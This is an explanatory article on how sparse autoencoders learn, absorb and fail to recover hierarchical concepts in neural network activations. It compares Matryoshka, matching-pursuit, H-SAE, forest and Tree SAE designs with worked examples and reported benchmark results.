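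Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one usually lowered the reconstruction error if the latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The researchers call such latents novel. Latents with a higher similarity usually raised the error, because the smaller dictionary already contained their information and the reconstruction then included it twice. These latents could replace similar ones but not simply be added alongside them. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar latent. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

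A small dictionary leaves out some of the model's features entirely, so it is not just a coarse summary of a large one. A branch missing from its hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Other latents in the large dictionaries each resembled several latents in the small ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so that only one is active. If blue and square are perpendicular vectors of length one, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the dog. But neither blue nor square includes the other. The penalty has produced a latent that looks like a child of both, even though colour and shape are independent properties in the data.

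To find such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in the first SAE's GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations from text. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

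The parts found by the meta-SAE closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine units that smaller ones keep separate. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. They also aren't all broader categories that the latent belongs under. For Einstein, "scientist" is such a category, but "Germany" is only an association, and the parts of a latent for the Android operating system include Californian cities. A meta-SAE may reveal that a latent has absorbed something, but a person must still decide whether the absorbed part is a more general concept or just an association.

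### Thresholds and the phase diagram

In the dog example, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so any positive weight λ on the sparsity penalty favours absorption. If using fewer latents made the reconstruction worse, λ would have to exceed a threshold to favour absorption.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive such a threshold for a different outcome, which they also call absorption. In their case, the parent's latent takes over from its children's latents. Suppose a text mentions k fruits, and each fruit contributes v + αrᵢ to the activation. Here v is the direction that all fruits share, rᵢ is a perpendicular direction specific to one fruit, and α is the size of the specific part. All these directions have length one, and the penalty charges λ for every active latent regardless of its strength. The costs are:

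- One latent per fruit: no error and a penalty of λk
- One "fruit" latent: an error of α²k and a penalty of λ

The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = ½, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five. One fruit has no threshold, because a "fruit" latent would leave an error without saving anything. The formula therefore can't predict when an "animal" latent stops activating on a text about one dog, and the researchers say it does not cover the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues describe. It does show that a stronger penalty can remove the lower levels of a hierarchy as well as leave gaps in the upper ones.

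The formula agreed with direct cost calculations in all 30 artificial settings, and trained TopK SAEs changed over close to the predicted point in 12 of 16. The evidence from Pythia-160m, a small language model, is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test requiring a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated threshold and its degree of absorption, but the result was +0.41, mostly because the families differed in size. They then developed a measure that compares how well a dictionary's directions match the parent and its children, and fixed it before testing new WordNet families. The correlation there was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these values, so the dictionaries do reflect something about real families. But steering with a parent's direction raised the scores of the parent's words by the same amount as steering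 with a child's direction, so the experiment doesn't separate a parent concept such as "fruit" from a child such as "apple".

A phase diagram shows which outcome to expect for each combination of settings. The MAIS research agenda proposed one for flat SAEs, in which the SAE recovers the true features at some settings and merges them at others. It also proves that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of both, as in the dog example. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) ran the proposed experiment on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. It varied the share of features arranged in parent-child pairs, the penalty weight and the dictionary size, for 165 combinations in all.

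No SAE recovered the full set of features or had a latent that met the definition of a merger, either in 200 training runs covering ten of the combinations or in 3,300 faster runs covering all of them. In the 200 runs, the reconstructions were almost perfect, but the typical true feature had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its nearest latent, below the 0.95 required for recovery. The SAEs activated about 12 to 28 times as many latents as the data required. Training for twice as long at one setting made almost no difference, nor did changing the share of nested features.

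These results do not contradict Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiments, which had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. In Plascencia's data, the features overlap and up to eight are active at once on average, which makes them much harder to separate. The SAEs were also the plain L1 type, without later improvements. So we don't yet know under what conditions recovery gives way to absorption. The experiment does show that a proof about the best possible dictionary may not describe the one that training finds, and that an SAE can have low reconstruction error even when its latents match almost none of the true features.

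### Does the tree come from the model or the penalty?

If a parent latent has to be active whenever its child is, the separate dictionary for dogs puts "dog" under "animal". In the merged dictionary, the two latents are never active together, so they look like siblings. The model, its activations and the reconstructions are the same in both cases, so only the penalty determines which hierarchy is learned, and it favors the wrong one. The two directions in the merged dictionary still have a cosine of 0.71, so the dictionary preserves the closeness of the concepts but not which one includes the other.

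Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study this kind of ordering for both single latents and combinations of them. They note that the ordering reflects the geometry the SAE has learned, not necessarily human meanings. They also prove a limit on splitting. The inputs on which several ReLU latents are all active form a convex region, so any input between two members also belongs to it. If the activations for some other animals lie between those for different dogs, no combination of these latents can be active on all the dogs without also being active on those animals, however large the dictionary is.

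Better training would not necessarily fix the hierarchy. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction loss in their simplified setting without recovering any true features. They also prove that hierarchical concepts create absorbed solutions where training can get stuck, because changing the encoder or decoder alone brings no improvement.

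Agreement between dictionaries does not rule out the penalty as the cause. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match. Most latents are therefore probably not random noise, but SAEs with the same penalty and training data could make the same mistakes. Comparisons across sizes and penalties are more informative, and they show that the absorption rate changes even though the model stays the same.

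The distinctions between latents are better evidence about the model than the hierarchy among them. The base64 latents differ in what the model predicts next, and the "short" latent carries information about spelling that the model uses. But the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary heavily affect whether a parent is active on its children, how many levels there are, and where a concept splits. The relations in a flat dictionary's tree are therefore only candidates, and each needs to be checked against the activations, for example by running a probe for the parent on examples of the child. Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries are trained in ways meant to build in the relations that flat dictionaries miss.

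## Do nested and tree-shaped dictionaries recover the hierarchy?

In the dog example, a flat dictionary can leave its "animal" latent inactive on dog texts without reconstructing the activation any worse, because the "dog" latent supplies the missing direction. Nested dictionaries penalize this by making part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation alone. Tree-shaped dictionaries also record which latent is the parent of which. Each design builds in assumptions about the hierarchy, so a match with a human taxonomy is evidence about the model only where those assumptions don't already guarantee the match.

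### Nesting by size

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors at every size:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

Here ĥ₁ is the reconstruction from only the first m₁ latents, ĥ₂ from the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Sparsity comes from an L1 penalty at every size or from a TopK-type rule.

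Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. The activation for a dog text is a + d. If the "animal" latent is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active with strength 1, only d is missing, and the error is 1. The whole dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption adds 1 to the total squared error on every dog text. With the strengths from the earlier table and an L1 penalty at both sizes, the loss on a dog text is 1 + 3λ without absorption and 2 + 1.41λ with it. Absorption lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63, whereas any positive λ was enough in the flat dictionary.

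The protection disappears if both latents are in the smallest dictionary, because the "dog" latent can then fill the gap there too. This can easily happen with common concepts, because the early places go to the latents that reduce the error most over the training data, which need not be the most general. "Dog" might well come before "fungus", which covers far more species but appears in fewer texts. A latent's place in the order is therefore only a rough guide to how general it is.

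Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data in 20 dimensions, with features arranged in a tree so that a child could appear only with its parent. A standard SAE again showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parents' latents stayed active alongside their children's, and the latents' directions closely matched the true ones. In this experiment, they drew the sizes of the nested dictionaries at random during training, so the boundaries between them varied. For their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, they used five fixed sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. Fixed sizes scored slightly better on their tests, but with them no boundary ever separates a parent and child in the same group.

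For a small model trained on children's stories, a flat dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as one for female names that covered both.

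The numbers for Gemma-2-2B come from SAEBench, a public suite of tests for sparse autoencoders that includes the first-letter test for absorption. The comparison is with a flat dictionary of the TopK type, and both dictionaries have an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | Matryoshka | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

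Two other SAEBench tests measure how well a dictionary isolates a concept. In one, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which nurses are always women. They then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. In the other, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether classifiers for other classes still work. The Matryoshka SAE did considerably better than all six flat designs on both tests. Its latents also had less in common with each other. A meta-SAE, which breaks latents into shared parts, explained 42% of the variance in their directions, compared with 55% for a flat dictionary of the same size.

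The design had no clear advantage on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know in advance which features of the board to look for. With many active latents, it did slightly worse on chess than other designs. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the chess model. Another possible reason is that facts about a board position form less of a hierarchy than words do, which would leave little absorption to prevent.

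These results made the method popular, and Google DeepMind used a Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. If a hierarchy changes from run to run, it can't be entirely a property of the model.

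A Matryoshka SAE also has no links between latents. It places "animal" before "dog", but its order doesn't show which of the later latents are children of "animal". To build a tree, you have to infer the links afterwards from which latents are active together.

### Hedging

A small dictionary has to cover many features with few latents, and this can distort the parents that nesting is supposed to protect. Suppose half the texts are about dogs and half are about cats, with activations a + d and a + c, where a, d and c are perpendicular vectors of length one. The smallest dictionary has room for one latent. If its direction is a, the error is 1 on every text. The direction 2a + d + c, scaled to length one, does better. On a dog text, this latent has a strength of 1.22 and gives the reconstruction

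a + ½d + ½c

This differs from a + d by ½d − ½c, so the squared error is only 0.5. No other single direction has a lower average error. The latent is active on every dog and cat text, so its examples suggest the label "animal", but its direction combines "animal" with half of "dog" and half of "cat". On a text about a trout, its strength would be 0.82, a third less than on dogs.

The larger dictionary does not correct the blend. It can add two child latents, d − c ("dog rather than cat") and c − d ("cat rather than dog"), which together with the blend reconstruct every text exactly. On a dog text, the latent strengths then sum to 1.93, compared with 2 for pure "animal" and "dog" latents, so the L1 penalty is also lower with the blend.

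*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem and studied it in even smaller dictionaries. It trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The child was present in a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent. The latent pointed mainly towards the parent, but its cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. A higher L1 penalty did not help, because the child never appeared without the parent, so mixing its direction into the latent did not make the latent active on any more inputs. A high enough penalty did remove the mixing when the two features were only correlated and the child sometimes appeared alone.

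To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and kept training it. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old one should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the affected range.

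In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used to link a page to style sheets and other files. Linking style sheets is the most common use of "rel", and the old latent had apparently included part of the style sheet concept.

Absorption makes the parent's latent less active when a child is present, while hedging makes it more active. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving each nested dictionary's error a weight β. In a test on artificial data with one parent and three children, using a small dictionary of one latent, a weight of zero led to absorption, a very high weight led to hedging, and β = 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked well. It improved three of the SAEBench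 scores compared with both a flat dictionary and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and absorption remained low. But the two tests of how well a dictionary isolates concepts gave their best scores at different weights, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one weight per dictionary cannot always balance the two effects for every parent and child at once.

### Nesting by sparsity

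Nesting can also apply to the number of active latents. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) reconstruct each input several times, using the k strongest latents in the whole dictionary and doubling k each time. The loss is again a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. They expect the few strongest latents to capture coarse concepts and the weaker ones to add detail.

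The dog example suggests a problem with this assumption. When k is 1, the separate dictionary can use only one of "animal" and "dog" on a dog text, so its error is 1. The merged dictionary rebuilds the text exactly, because its "dog" latent has the direction a + d. When k is 2, both dictionaries rebuild it exactly. So as long as there is room for a "dog" latent, this loss favours the merger that nesting by size discourages.

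Zaigrajew and colleagues trained dictionaries on CLIP, a model that represents images and their captions in the same space. They mainly measured the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and did not test for absorption. On ImageNet photographs, a version with 6,144 latents and extra weight on small k left 83% of its latents inactive and 0.7% of the variance unexplained. An L1 dictionary with slightly better accuracy (0.4% unexplained) left only 65% inactive.

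Their evidence for a hierarchy is that reconstruction keeps improving as latents are added in order of strength, while TopK dictionaries stop improving soon after the k used in training. This shows that the order is useful for reconstruction, but not that the early latents are more general. Principal component analysis, which orders directions by the variance they explain, would also improve steadily without producing a hierarchy of parents and children. The researchers used ImageNet's images but did not compare their latents with its class tree.

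### Matching pursuit

A standard encoder computes all latents at the same time. The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, extracts them one after another:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat with what is left, for a fixed number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latent just chosen, though Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too. If the "animal" part of an activation is the largest, the encoder removes it first and then looks for "dog" in what remains. This fits Park and colleagues' theory, in which a child's vector is its parent's plus a perpendicular piece. The design assumes that different levels are perpendicular but allows siblings such as "dog"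 and "wolf" to have similar directions.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested their design on an artificial tree in which siblings had similar directions. They report that the design learned this structure faithfully, while standard and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct it.

However, the order of extraction does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains a latent with the direction a + d, it matches a dog text better than "animal" does (1.41 against 1). The encoder chooses it first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so "animal" does not activate. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 Small, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions of the four designs but did worse than ordinary TopK dictionaries on absorption and splitting.

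### A small dictionary under each latent

The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) of Muchane and colleagues, which runs a small dictionary only when the latent above it is active, follows Park and colleagues' theory more literally. It builds an activation from contributions of the form

dog + (corgi, given dog)

The first part comes from a top-level latent. The second comes from a dictionary of 16 or 64 child latents, which works in a space of four or eight dimensions and can use one child at a time. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that the top-level latents describe something themselves instead of only switching on their children.

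This design fixes much of the tree in advance. The tree has two levels, every parent has the same number of children, and siblings exclude each other. Each child has one parent, so a concept with two parents, like "field" under "integral domain" and "division ring", would have to appear twice. The gate prevents absorption only between the two levels, so if "animal" and "dog" are both top-level latents, "dog" can still absorb "animal".

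Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a flat dictionary with the same number of top-level latents, and training took hardly any more computation. On the first-letter test, absorption was lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

They also compared the eight most active latents at the end of a sentence with those for its translation. English and French sentences shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 for the flat dictionary. French and Spanish sentences shared 5.1, compared with 4.4. A latent that activates across languages is closer to a concept than one for a French full stop, so this is some evidence that the top level became more general.

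The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples, in which the children of a latent can be kinds, aspects, places or spellings. A latent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. A latent for airports has children for American airports, the word "airport" and airport size, and only the first is a kind of airport. "Stanford" appears under "Bay Area", the region where it is located.

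### A forest with learned links

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let training determine the links. They train four dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents together. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, and each latent can have at most one parent in the next smaller dictionary. Every 5,000 training steps, they reassign parents according to the similarity of the latents' encoder vectors. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, so the result is a forest rather than a single tree.

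The loss includes a term for every parent with children:

‖(parent's contribution) − (sum of its children's contributions)‖²

Training also occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's. Both steps assume that the children together can replace the parent. In an H-SAE, "corgi" adds detail to "dog", but in the forest, "corgi" has to contain everything "dog" contributes, because its dictionary works without the smaller one. The parent term therefore isn't zero even for a perfect hierarchy. If "animal" contributes a and "dog" contributes a + d, the term is 1 on a text about dogs. Luo and colleagues give the term a weight of only 0.01 and found that higher weights eventually harmed the reconstruction.

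To find out what joint training adds, they trained four separate dictionaries and linked their latents afterwards by the same rule. The table shows how often the parent was active when the child was, and the reverse, averaged over all linked pairs:

| | Parent active, given child: forest | Linked afterwards | Child active, given parent: forest | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% | 40% | 33% |
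| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% | 20% | 18% |

Joint training improved every figure, and the two directions differ as expected if the parents are more general. But a strict hierarchy needs 100% in the first column. On average, the parent was inactive for 23% of its child's activations in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and 65% in Qwen3-4B. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the method or the model is responsible. The parent may be inactive because of absorption within its dictionary, or the model's activations may not be hierarchical there.

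On the first-letter test, the absorption score for the largest dictionary fell from 0.16 to 0.08, although the researchers had not designed the method to reduce absorption. For the smallest, the score was slightly higher than in the separately trained dictionary (0.017 against 0.012). Small dictionaries have little absorption to begin with but are the most prone to hedging, which Luo and colleagues did not measure.

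They also had a language model read texts that strongly activated two linked latents and judge whether one latent's concept was a more specific version of the other's. In a sample of 5,000, the model accepted more links from the forest than from the separate dictionaries. None of the papers on these designs compares the learned links with WordNet, so this test comes closest to a comparison with human categories. But the model did not have to identify which latent was the parent. A link with "science" under "physics" would pass as easily as the correct one, so the result supports the grouping but not the direction of the links.

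### Why firing together is not enough

Both the H-SAE and the forest rely on a parent being active when its child is. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and argue that it does not show that the two are related in meaning. In one counterexample, a latent with no recognizable meaning was active on 20% of all tokens, so it completely covered many narrower latents and counted as their parent. Another latent responded to time expressions such as "today" and "morning". It covered a latent for particular weekdays, as it should, but also one for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", on which it was only weakly active.

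They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each child, they train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active, and use the probe's direction p as the direction of the child's concept. The score of a link is

min(p · child's direction, p · parent's direction)

where all the directions have length one. A high score means that both latents help to build the concept. If p points along a + d, the pure "animal" and "dog" latents each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. An unrelated parent scores about zero.

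The merged dictionary also scores 0.71, although its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs, so the reconstruction condition cannot replace coverage. Cao and colleagues found a real case where the reconstruction condition alone would have made "Monday" a kind of prefix, because the probe for a "Monday" latent matched a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" better than it matched the latent for time.

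Whether the condition is met depends on the probe. A direction that only separates dogs from other animals would be close to d, and "animal" would then score near zero even though the link is correct. The probe also learns its concept from the child latent's own activity, so a high score shows that the two latents are consistent with each other, not that either matches a human concept.

Tree SAE combines ideas from the earlier designs. Its latents are arranged in two or four layers, and each has a parent in an earlier layer or is attached to the root. A latent with a parent can be active only when the parent is, which guarantees coverage. As in nesting by size, the loss adds up the errors after each layer. Cao and colleagues show in a simplified case that this loss rules out a parent that contributes nothing to the child's concept, while the ordinary loss allows one.

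The method links children to parents based on reconstruction error, not similarity. During training, it moves latents that have been inactive for ten million tokens under parents whose inputs still have large errors. This assumes that the concepts with the worst reconstruction need more children, so a concept could get many children just because it is frequent or poorly reconstructed. Halfway through training, the method moves any latents that are still inactive to the root, where they no longer need a parent.

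For their main test, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parent latents from each GPT-2 Small dictionary. Most of the dictionaries had about 24,000 latents. A link counted as correct if the parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had clearly more correct links than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and TopK dictionaries at every sparsity level. This remained true when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and inferred links from activity in all four designs, so the advantage does not come only from having built-in links. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and had better reconstructions.

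The test favours Cao and colleagues' design because it uses the definition of a hierarchy that they built into training. Some of the built-in links still failed the reconstruction condition, and the rigid tree left more latents permanently inactive than other designs did. The tree also describes only part of each activation. In the two-layer version with 32 active latents, 26 were in the top layer and only 6 in the lower, even though the lower layer contained three quarters of the dictionary.

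## How do learned hierarchies score when they are measured?

Cao and colleagues counted the links that met their own definition of a hierarchy, and most of the other designs also came with their own tests. Comparing the designs fairly requires criteria that apply to all of them. Grandien and colleagues drew up such criteria from older research on taxonomies and recent work on SAEs, and applied them to six types of SAE trained on images. Their scores can be calculated without a human taxonomy, which makes them easy to apply but limits what a high score means.

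### Seven requirements

One requirement concerns single latents, two concern the graph of parents and children, and four concern what latents do together on particular images.

| Requirement | What it demands | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can understand the latent's concept | Similarity of the images that activate the latent |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
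| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent resemble each other | Similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | Formula below |
| Activation dominance | The parent is at least as strong as the child | Formula below |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images with at least one active child |
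| Conditional correlation | The parent gets stronger as its children do | Formula below |

Let p(x) and c(x) be the strengths of a parent and a child on image x. Then:

implication = (images where both are active) / (images where the child is active)

dominance = (images where both are active and p(x) ≥ c(x)) / (images where both are active)

correlation = Spearman's correlation between p(x) and the strength of the parent's strongest child, over images where at least one child is active

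Grandien and colleagues expect dominance and correlation to hold on average but not on every image. A photograph can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash.

### Soft absorption

Hard absorption lowers the implication score because the parent is inactive on some of the child's images. Dominance and correlation can reveal soft absorption, in which both latents are active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger.

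Suppose four pictures of dogs all contain one unit of the "animal" direction, and the "dog" latent is stronger in each picture than in the one before. If the "dog" latent supplies half a unit of "animal" for every unit of its own strength, the "animal" latent only has to supply the rest:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" latent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
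| "Animal" latent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Implication is a perfect 1, since "animal" is active on every picture. But dominance is only ¼, and the correlation is −1.

Low scores can also occur without absorption. If the "dog" latent supplied none of the "animal" direction, the "animal" latent would have a strength of 1 on all four pictures. Dominance would then be ½, and there would be no correlation, because the parent would not vary. This pattern follows from Park and colleagues' theory, in which every member of a category has the same projection on the category's vector. A correlation near zero is therefore ambiguous, and only a negative one clearly points to soft absorption.

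### Building a graph from co-activation

Most SAE designs don't say which latent is the parent of which, so Grandien and colleagues inferred the links from co-activation, using a method by Wittenmayer and co-workers. They recorded the activity of the latents on 500,000 captioned images from the web and computed for each pair:

link(p, c) = (sum of c(x) over images where both are active) / (sum of c(x) over images where c is active)

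This is the implication score with each image weighted by the child's strength on it. If a child has strengths of 3, 1 and 1 on three images and the parent is active on the first two, the weighted score is 4/5, whereas the unweighted score is 2/3. The researchers drew a link from the parent to the child if the weighted score reached 0.9.

They ignored latents that were active on fewer than 20 images, and afterwards removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. They also removed any latent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary, because Cao and colleagues had found that very frequent latents were false parents of many others. Finally, they deleted links that a longer path already implied, and calculated the scores on another 500,000 images.

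The threshold of 0.9 largely fixes the implication score in advance, so the score is little help in judging which design is better. The threshold also hides hard absorption. If "dog" switches "animal" off, the graph has no link between them, so the failure doesn't affect any of the link scores. The size of the graph is therefore informative too, because a design with a lot of hard absorption will have fewer links.

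### Six designs on three encoders

The researchers trained each type of SAE on three image encoders. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, the SAEs worked on patches of an image instead of the whole image. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents. The comparison included the flat TopK SAE, four designs from the previous section, and EWG-SAE, which divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.

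The table shows how many latents ended up in the graph, averaged over three training runs. The number in brackets is how many of them were at the third level or deeper.

| SAE type | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 (80) | 833 (102) | 854 (28) |
| EWG-SAE | 974 (3) | 465 (1) | 1,096 (6) |
| Size-nested Matryoshka | 1,012 (2) | 428 (0) | 639 (14) |
| Sparsity-nested Matryoshka | 3,341 (1,147) | 1,976 (315) | 2,905 (588) |
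| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 245 (0) |
| H-SAE | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) |

Most of the graphs have little below the second level. H-SAE has exactly two levels because its architecture fixes the number. The flat dictionary on DINOv2 is a partial exception, with 12% of its graph at the third level or deeper.

The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP or DINOv2. On Gemma-4, two of the three runs produced a single parent with hundreds of children. Grandien and colleagues suspect that the SAE's step-by-step encoder keeps similar latents from being active together. They could build a graph on CLIP with an older measure, which compares the strengths of two latents on the inputs where one of them is active. But in that graph, the parent was active on only 12% of its child's images.

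The flat dictionary did surprisingly well on CLIP. Its graph covered a third of the latents, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were alike. It was weak on dominance, correlation and refinement. The size-nested Matryoshka SAE, which had much less absorption than a flat dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' first-letter test, did better on co-activation overall. But its latents were hardly more coherent than random sets of images, and its children were about equally likely to be more or less specific than their parents.

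The sparsity-nested Matryoshka SAE had the deepest graphs and a high refinement score, although its most general latents were rarely active at the same time as their children. The depth is surprising, since a loss that rewards good reconstruction from very few latents should favour merging "animal" and "dog" into one latent. This may be because the smallest number of active latents in training was 64, and other terms of the loss allowed up to all 6,144, so a parent and its child could easily both be active. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activity might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

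Some of this depth probably comes from near-duplicates. If one latent is active on 100 images and another on 80 of the same images, the second counts as a child of the first, even if both respond to the same concept. To look for redundancy, the researchers divided the number of images on which two siblings were both active by the number on which at least one was. Around 1,700 latents of the sparsity-nested SAE on CLIP, about half the graph, had a ratio above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Specificity also rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly changed below that.

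H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its children are active only when their parents are, so implication and refinement are high by design. But its abstractness score was close to 0, where random links would give 0.5, meaning that the children were almost never more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues looked at some of the images and found that this was mostly because the children had no recognizable concept. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to either. The children in Muchane and colleagues' text examples were much easier to recognize. Grandien and colleagues' version had only 361 parents and worked on images, so the failure may not carry over to larger dictionaries for language models.

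All the designs with a graph had some soft absorption. The average correlation between parents and children was above zero, but each design had a substantial number of parents that got weaker as their children got stronger.

### Why the cause is probably SAE training

Grandien and colleagues take it as a strong indication that the way SAEs are trained causes shallow or inconsistent hierarchies. The encoder could also be responsible, since it might not represent the levels between "animal" and "owl", but the SAE designs' strengths and weaknesses stayed much the same across three encoders with very different training. Changing only the SAE on CLIP changed the number of latents at the third level or deeper from 2 to 1,147. The encoder did affect the size of the graphs. DINOv2's graphs were smaller, and two random images have an average similarity of only about 0.01 in DINOv2, far lower than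 in CLIP.

This evidence is convincing for the differences between designs. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs but not how the designs compared. The evidence is less conclusive for the weaknesses the designs share, because all the SAEs used the same source of images and all but H-SAE used the same method of building the graph. A different collection of images, such as one with many species of owl, would test whether the hierarchies lack some levels because the images do.

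### Angels among birds and billiards under "pool"

In the sparsity-nested SAE on CLIP, a "birds" latent has various types of bird beneath it, and chickens are divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. Angels are also among the birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. A rooster is a kind of chicken, but an egg is not, and an angel is not a kind of bird. The links follow what things look like or appear with, because that is all co-activation can detect.

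In the other example, a "pool" latent has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. Billiard tables don't look much like swimming pools, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where the same word describes both. WordNet avoids this mistake by giving each sense of "pool" its own set. SAE training therefore seems to determine how consistently parents and children are active, but the encoder can determine which concepts are grouped together.

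The scores are poorly suited to detecting this error because they measure image similarity with the embeddings of the encoder under study. CLIP's tendency to place swimming pools near billiards therefore also raises the similarity score of these two siblings.

Some groups are even less coherent. One latent with the automatically generated label "asheville" mostly responded to birds flying against an open sky, while some of its children responded to pictures of the moon and of plants. Several children of another latent, labelled "moroccan", responded to placeholder images.

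### Latents against the ImageNet tree

In an appendix, Grandien and colleagues used a human taxonomy to test their scores rather than the learned graphs. They treated each ImageNet class as a perfect latent, active on all images of that class and no others. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86.

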